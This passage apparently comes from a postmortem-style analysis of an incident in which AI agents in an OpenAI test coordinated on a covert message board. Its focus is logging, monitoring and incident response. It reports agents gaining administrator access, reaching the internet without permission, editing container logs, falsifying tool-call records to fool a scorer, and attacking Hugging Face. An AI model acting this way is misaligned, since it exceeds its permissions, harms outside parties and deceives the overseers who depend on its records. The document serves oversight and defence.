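The records also lacked a reliable identity for each agent. Many agents used the package store with one shared credential, and after OpenAI removed that credential in early July, at least some used the store anonymously. An access log would have had no account names to distinguish them. The investigators had to search the transcripts for a message to find out which agent wrote it. If each agent had had its own credential, a single lookup could have identified the writer.

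The agents also couldn't be sure who had written a message, because any of them could post under any name. After one accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, 19 agents published public keys and signed 429 messages to prove authorship.

### Gaps that separate storage would have closed

Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment on a larger machine. When a container reset, the agent's memory and transcript returned to an earlier state, erasing the record of its latest actions. One agent later found messages on the board that it had written but no longer remembered. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after discovering the board. Some transcripts also stopped too early, one of them two hours before the agent's last traced message. If the software had sent each event to a separate store as it happened,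 the resets wouldn't have erased anything already sent.

Separate recording worked where OpenAI used it. Agents often edited or deleted the log files inside their containers, but this did not change the transcripts, which a different mechanism had produced.

Agents falsified some tool-call records, so that the command or output in the transcript differed from the real one. The investigators found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they can't rule out subtler ones because their automated search missed some cases they already knew about. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer they expected, and rarely considered deceiving people.

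A hash chain wouldn't have exposed these records or the false logs that Dai and colleagues produced. A second record of each tool call, made on a machine the agent can't control, could have exposed them.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the investigators' transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use different logs. The two reports do not resolve this.

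The message board was also poorly protected. Agents gained administrator access to the package store on 13 July, and OpenAI copied the board a week later. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete or change messages but had no transcripts from the week before the copy. Regular copies stored outside the agents' reach would have revealed any later change.

Leaving the old messages and files in place also helped later agents. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

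### How far back the records went

OpenAI traced the first file that agents wrote to the store to 20 April, the first message to 12 May and the first internet access through the store to 26 May. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July. By then, a 30-day log would have lost the records of all three events, and a 90-day log would have deleted the record of the April file about four hours before the alert. Even a short log would have covered the July attack, which was at most 11 days old, but longer retention mattered for finding out how the behaviour began.

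Retained reasoning was especially useful when OpenAI went back through millions of earlier runs. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them over the course of one training run. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, had also risen sharply. Metadata would have shown that an agent wrote a file, but not that the agent was using it to ask other agents for help.

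It is less clear what happened to the messages from before July. OpenAI reports that it took the compromised store offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. The investigators write that, according to OpenAI, the switch to a new store on 6 July erased all messages on the earlier board. These accounts can both be true if OpenAI kept the old disks and the new store started empty. OpenAI's list of events includes messages from May and June, which suggests that at least some survived. But the investigators received only one transcript from before 6 July, so public knowledge of those weeks depends almost entirely on OpenAI.

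### What it cost to read the evidence

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI initially limited them to 40 million tokens per minute, then raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third.

If the average transcript has 5 million tokens, one pass over all 1,300 transcripts covers 6.5 billion tokens. The investigators made 12 such passes, each to find a particular behaviour, such as deceiving people or communicating outside the board. The table shows how long this takes at each limit if nothing else slows it down. For comparison, it also includes the 346 billion tokens of new text the reference fleet produces each day.

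| Tokens per minute | One pass | Twelve passes | One day of the reference fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 2.7 hours | 33 hours | 6 days |
| 180 million | 36 minutes | 7.2 hours | 32 hours |
| 400 million | 16 minutes | 3.3 hours | 14 hours |

At the lowest limit, the twelve passes alone would have taken up most of a two-day intrusion. If a fleet operator with that limit wanted a model to read everything, the backlog would grow by five days of reading every day.

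Reading the transcripts costs far more than storing them. At four bytes per token, they would take up 26 GB, which costs about 60 cents a month in S3 Standard. People couldn't have read them instead, because one pass at 250 words a minute would take more than 160 working years.

### Doubts about the AI analysts

The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Safety filters hindered the work, as they had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI gave the team access without them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the team could check properly.

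Some errors were serious. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool records, which only follow-up work uncovered.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent's account didn't make the deception clear. The team asked a second agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

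GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed a lie. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say that without AI, the investigation would have been impossible in the time available.

Hugging Face avoided part of this problem without knowing it, because GLM-5.2 comes from a different developer than the attacking models. But its disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis, so the accuracy is less well documented than the speed. An investigator can measure accuracy by giving the AI analysts some transcripts that people have already checked and counting what the AI analysts miss. Repeating the most important searches with a second developer's model would also help, although two models can make the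 same mistake.

### Warnings that people saw

Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* suggests that the main lesson is how little companies can see of what their agents do. That was a reasonable reading of Hugging Face's timeline. OpenAI's own report, which came out a month later, points to a different problem, because staff had noticed the behaviour several times before the attack:

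- **Around 26 May**, an internal team observed an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access.
- **On 27 June**, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **On 5 July**, after heavy agent traffic had brought down the store, staff found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI replaced the store, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July.

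Even after the third warning, the managers responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. A new board appeared the day after testing resumed. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) explains this period better. Longer retention or faster searches would have helped little, because the evidence had already reached people who could have acted on it. Linking the records of the three incidents might have helped by showing the staff who handled the outage what their colleagues had found eight days earlier.

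Hugging Face may also have lost time because much of the attack took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

OpenAI now plans to have models monitor the reasoning and actions of all its agents that can use tools. Earlier monitoring of this kind focused on internal coding agents, not on research tests like ExploitGym. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and to page them at any hour in the most serious cases. It is also adding sensors on the host machines, outside the agents' containers, and tools to stop a test quickly.

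OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and seldom tried to disguise their reasoning. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it made this assessment. It also gives no false alarm rate, which matters because staff who get dozens of false alarms a night will soon start to dismiss them.

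A new rule for responding to alerts may matter more. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so under this rule the test should have stopped two weeks before the attack.
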